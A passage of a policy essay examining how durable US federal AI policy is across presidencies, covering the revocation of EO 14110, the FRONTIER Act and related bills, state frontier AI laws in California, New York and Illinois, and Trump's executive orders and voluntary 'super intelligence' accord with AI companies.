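In August, members of Congress made the narrower complaint that the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Publishing guidance documents does not resolve that complaint. NIST lists assessments from 2025 and 2026 of particular models, but the models it names are mostly Chinese, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. In 2024 the institute had published its findings on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

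### The statutes behind an "uncodified" order

The argument's second premise was that Congress had not codified EO 14110. This was true of the order as a whole, but Congress had already legislated for several things in it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write the risk framework. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required the inventories. The AI Training Act, also of 2022, is the basis for the AI courses that OMB and the General Services Administration offer to federal employees.

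When a commenter on the draft of M-24-10 doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that did not meet its safeguards, OMB (2024) cited the two statutes on government AI. Those statutes also gave the memorandum a wider reach than the order, because Congress had included the independent regulatory agencies in its definition of "agency". Young's memorandum therefore covered those agencies, and Vought's still does.

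Parts of the policy that Congress had required lasted in some form. Where a statute only gave the executive branch a power, the outcome depended on who held it. Commerce kept using its general powers to run AISI, which still had no statute of its own in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill that month to provide one. Commerce did not finish its reporting rule under the Defense Production Act before Biden left office.

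The requirement to appoint chief AI officers is an exception. Young had based it on EO 14110, and Vought kept it after the revocation by basing it on two of Trump's orders, which shows that an administration can preserve a policy it likes without help from Congress.

The statutes also did not settle the content of what they required. Vought did not need to consult Congress to remove the equity duties Young had imposed, but he could not lawfully have withdrawn M-24-10 without replacing it. A statutory duty did not ensure quick action either. Congress required the memorandum in 2020, but OMB did not issue it until March 2024, five months after Biden ordered it.

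## Lessons drawn about making AI policy last

After Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025, anyone who had warned of this could say that they had been right and that Congress should now legislate. Others wanted the states to act in place of Congress, thought that policy Congress had never authorised deserved to lapse, or hoped to start with voluntary arrangements and turn them into law later. Meanwhile, Trump was making his own policy on advanced models by executive order.

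### Codification in Congress

A statute would protect AI policy from the next president. Congress can also give the executive branch powers that a president cannot create alone, such as the authority to demand independent audits of AI companies.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to write AI policy into law since 2024. In September of that year the House Science Committee approved his bill to give NIST a permanent AI centre, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. Obernolte had also co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that he based his next attempt on the task force's recommendations.

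He released that attempt on 4 June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive bipartisan framework on AI to date. Its main duties would fall on companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced ones, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish plans for managing risk, disclose what their models can do and report safety incidents. The draft would also make CAISI a statutory body and have it oversee outside audits. In return, federal law would preempt, or override, state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

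In an accompanying op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the executive order on frontier models Trump had signed two days earlier was insufficient, and that lasting rules would need Congress. Biden's order had drawn the same warning, which Obernolte, a Republican, was applying to an order from a president of his own party.

The draft met objections from both sides. A House Democratic commission on AI refused to support it in its current form. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, worried that it did too little to protect innovation and wanted broader preemption. A safety group complained that the draft did not do enough about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate had no comparable proposal.

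Obernolte then introduced parts of the draft separately. The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which he introduced on 18 June, deals only with the centre at NIST and would establish it by amending the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The House Science Committee sent the bill to the full House a week later by 29 votes to 0, after adding work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research. That vote is the bill's last reported step. By the same margin, the committee approved a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent.

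The rules for companies went into a more contentious bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The bill bases developers' duties on their size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Licensed outside organisations would continually assess the largest developers. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Biden did not claim this power in EO 14110.

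LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, spent August pressing for a committee session in September. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The same month, the Senate blocked a Republican senator's bill to make developers install a shutdown mechanism, one of several proposals described in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

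The FRONTIER Act was still unfinished on 1 December. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote that she was updating it to give independent evaluators a place inside the largest laboratories and to let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for regulation, but it may still not become law. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects that any AI bill will have to be modest enough to survive a veto.

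Congress has enacted AI legislation over a veto before. It put the National AI Initiative Act into the annual defence bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto, and the Act became law on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

### How much a statute protects

The Act partly codified an order on AI that Trump had signed in February 2019. That policy survived Biden's presidency, but codification may not be the reason, because Biden also kept a second Trump order before Congress required him to. Trump signed that order, on the government's own use of AI, in December 2020. Biden had left it in place for nearly two years when Congress wrote its requirement for inventories of AI systems into law in 2022.

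Both orders probably survived because Biden had few objections to them. His administration also wanted agencies to list their AI systems and NIST to write standards. Two orders and one change of president are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the strict form of the argument's conclusion, that AI policy cannot last without a statute.

Biden never tried to undo Trump's first-term AI policies, so they cannot show how well a statute protects a policy from a president who dislikes it. Had he revoked the 2019 order, NIST would still have had to write its risk framework, because Congress had required one. OMB's memorandum on agencies' use of AI is a better test. Vought had to issue a replacement but could leave out the equity duties, which suggests that how much a statute protects a policy depends on how much detail Congress puts into it.

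A law can also authorise spending on an office without providing the money, which Congress must later appropriate. The June bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre at NIST from 2027 to 2032, twice its present budget. Roll Call reports that Obernolte himself called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because no one could yet say how much the centre needed.

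Congress can leave an office on the statute books without funding it. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science, but it never repealed the law that created the office. A president who disliked a statutory AI centre could leave its director's post vacant or give its staff little to do. The centre at NIST has already lost two directors in 2026, and a statute alone would not have kept either of them. A statute could still stop a president from abolishing the centre and make it easier for Congress to ask why its work had stopped.

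### State laws

A president cannot revoke a state law, so the states are an obvious alternative when Congress does not act. In January 2025, the month Trump revoked EO 14110, California state senator Tom Umberg called on his state to act. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI law by Scott Wiener, who had argued a year and a half earlier that executive orders were not enough. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's first, broader bill.

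Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In some respects these laws require more of companies than Biden's order, which required reports to the government but no published framework or outside audit.

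The weakness of state AI laws is that Congress can override them. Trahan recounts that in 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on such laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House then failed to get a ban into a defence bill.

Trump instead signed an executive order, EO 14365, in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told Commerce to identify the laws it considered onerous and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. These measures can make a state law expensive to defend, but they cannot repeal it. Trump acknowledged that limit by asking his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

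The order does not seem to have deterred the states most determined to legislate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its law seven months after that. The order may have had more effect on states with smaller budgets or less interest in AI, but bills that were never introduced are hard to count.

A proposed federal statute, the FRONTIER Act, now threatens the state laws more than Trump's order does. It would preempt new state obligations on transparency about risk, audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of all three laws, though states could still protect consumers and minors. Its supporters want one national standard. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, prefers that to a "fifty-state patchwork". *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress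 should take charge because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

That is a reasonable argument about who should decide, but it does not settle whether the policy would last longer. If Congress replaced three working state laws with a weaker federal one, companies would have fewer duties, and the weaker law would be just as hard to repeal. The June draft limited this risk by letting preemption expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

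### The case for letting the policy lapse

Other critics thought Biden's policy should be easy to cancel. Thierer, Chilson and the Cato Institute's Jennifer Huddleston, who testified together in March 2024, regarded the order as presidential overreach. Their position implies that policy Congress never authorised should not bind anyone for long. The conservative magazine National Review raised a similar objection to AISI.

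On this view, revocation is a safeguard, because a president who cannot persuade Congress can act only for as long as voters keep electing presidents who agree. The objection is strongest against the reporting requirement, which imposed a duty on private companies. It is much weaker against the rest of the order, in which Biden mostly instructed officials who already worked for him. It is also weak against AISI, which tested companies' models only with their agreement.

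By the critics' own standard, Trump's EO 14365 should be less durable than Biden's EO 14110 was. Congress had only failed to codify Biden's order, whereas the Senate had voted almost unanimously against a ban on state AI laws five months before Trump tried to suppress those laws by order.

The overreach critique is also compatible with legislation. Londono, writing for the same think tank as Huddleston, wants the new Congress to pass a light-touch AI law. He would presumably reject most of what Trahan is drafting, but they agree that Congress should write the rules.

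### Voluntary testing and soft law

Trump's own AI policy relies heavily on executive orders. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) lists among his achievements the removal of Biden's policies, the AI Action Plan, and orders from July and December 2025. A successor could reverse all of these without Congress.

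The fact sheet accompanied EO 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Akin Gump. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

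Critics have made two complaints about Trump's EO 14409 that are easy to confuse. The more common one is that the order is voluntary, so a company can decline to take part even while Trump is in office. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits Trump with the basic structure of a workable system but faults him for not making it mandatory. The other complaint is that the order may not outlast his presidency. Obernolte and Trahan came closest to making this complaint when they said that lasting rules need Congress. They are right about the law, since the next president could revoke EO 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's EO 14110.

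Making an AI policy last and making it compulsory are separate problems. If Congress wrote Trump's testing programme into statute unchanged, companies could still refuse to take part. Biden made reporting compulsory, but through an order that his successor could cancel. The FRONTIER Act is meant to solve both problems, which helps to explain why it is harder to pass than the bill on the centre at NIST.

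In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu treats the voluntary programme as a possible first step. Liu classes EO 14409 as "soft law", a term for frameworks and codes of conduct that carry no legal penalty. Governments can introduce soft law quickly and change it as the technology changes, and companies that help to write the rules have less reason to fight them. Liu proposes using such arrangements as a foundation for statutes, and warns that leaving them in place indefinitely would produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

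History offers some support for this. Trump's 2019 order led to a statute in less than two years. But that statute mostly directed agencies to do research and write guidance, which few companies had reason to oppose. Testing of unreleased models has moved more slowly. Liu calls EO 14409 the first federal review framework for frontier models, yet AISI's first testing agreements date from August 2024. More than two years later, companies still take part by choice. Voluntary testing may delay a statute, because legislators who see companies cooperating have less reason to require it.

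### "Super intelligence" and the September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed EO 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" where they would have written "artificial intelligence". It is among the easiest of his AI orders to reverse, since a successor could restore the old term in a sentence. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term does not alter existing statutes or regulations. The legal definition of AI is in the National AI Initiative Act, which a president cannot change alone, so Trump told his science adviser to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Until Congress adopts one, the laws that agencies carry out will still refer to "artificial intelligence".

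The same day, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord currently creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of codifying it later.

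The accord is not an executive order, so the next president would not need to revoke it. The White House could stop asking whether the companies were keeping their promises. The companies could also abandon the accord while Trump was still president, though this would do some harm to their reputation and their relations with him. A successor who wanted to keep the accord would have no legal means of holding the companies to it.
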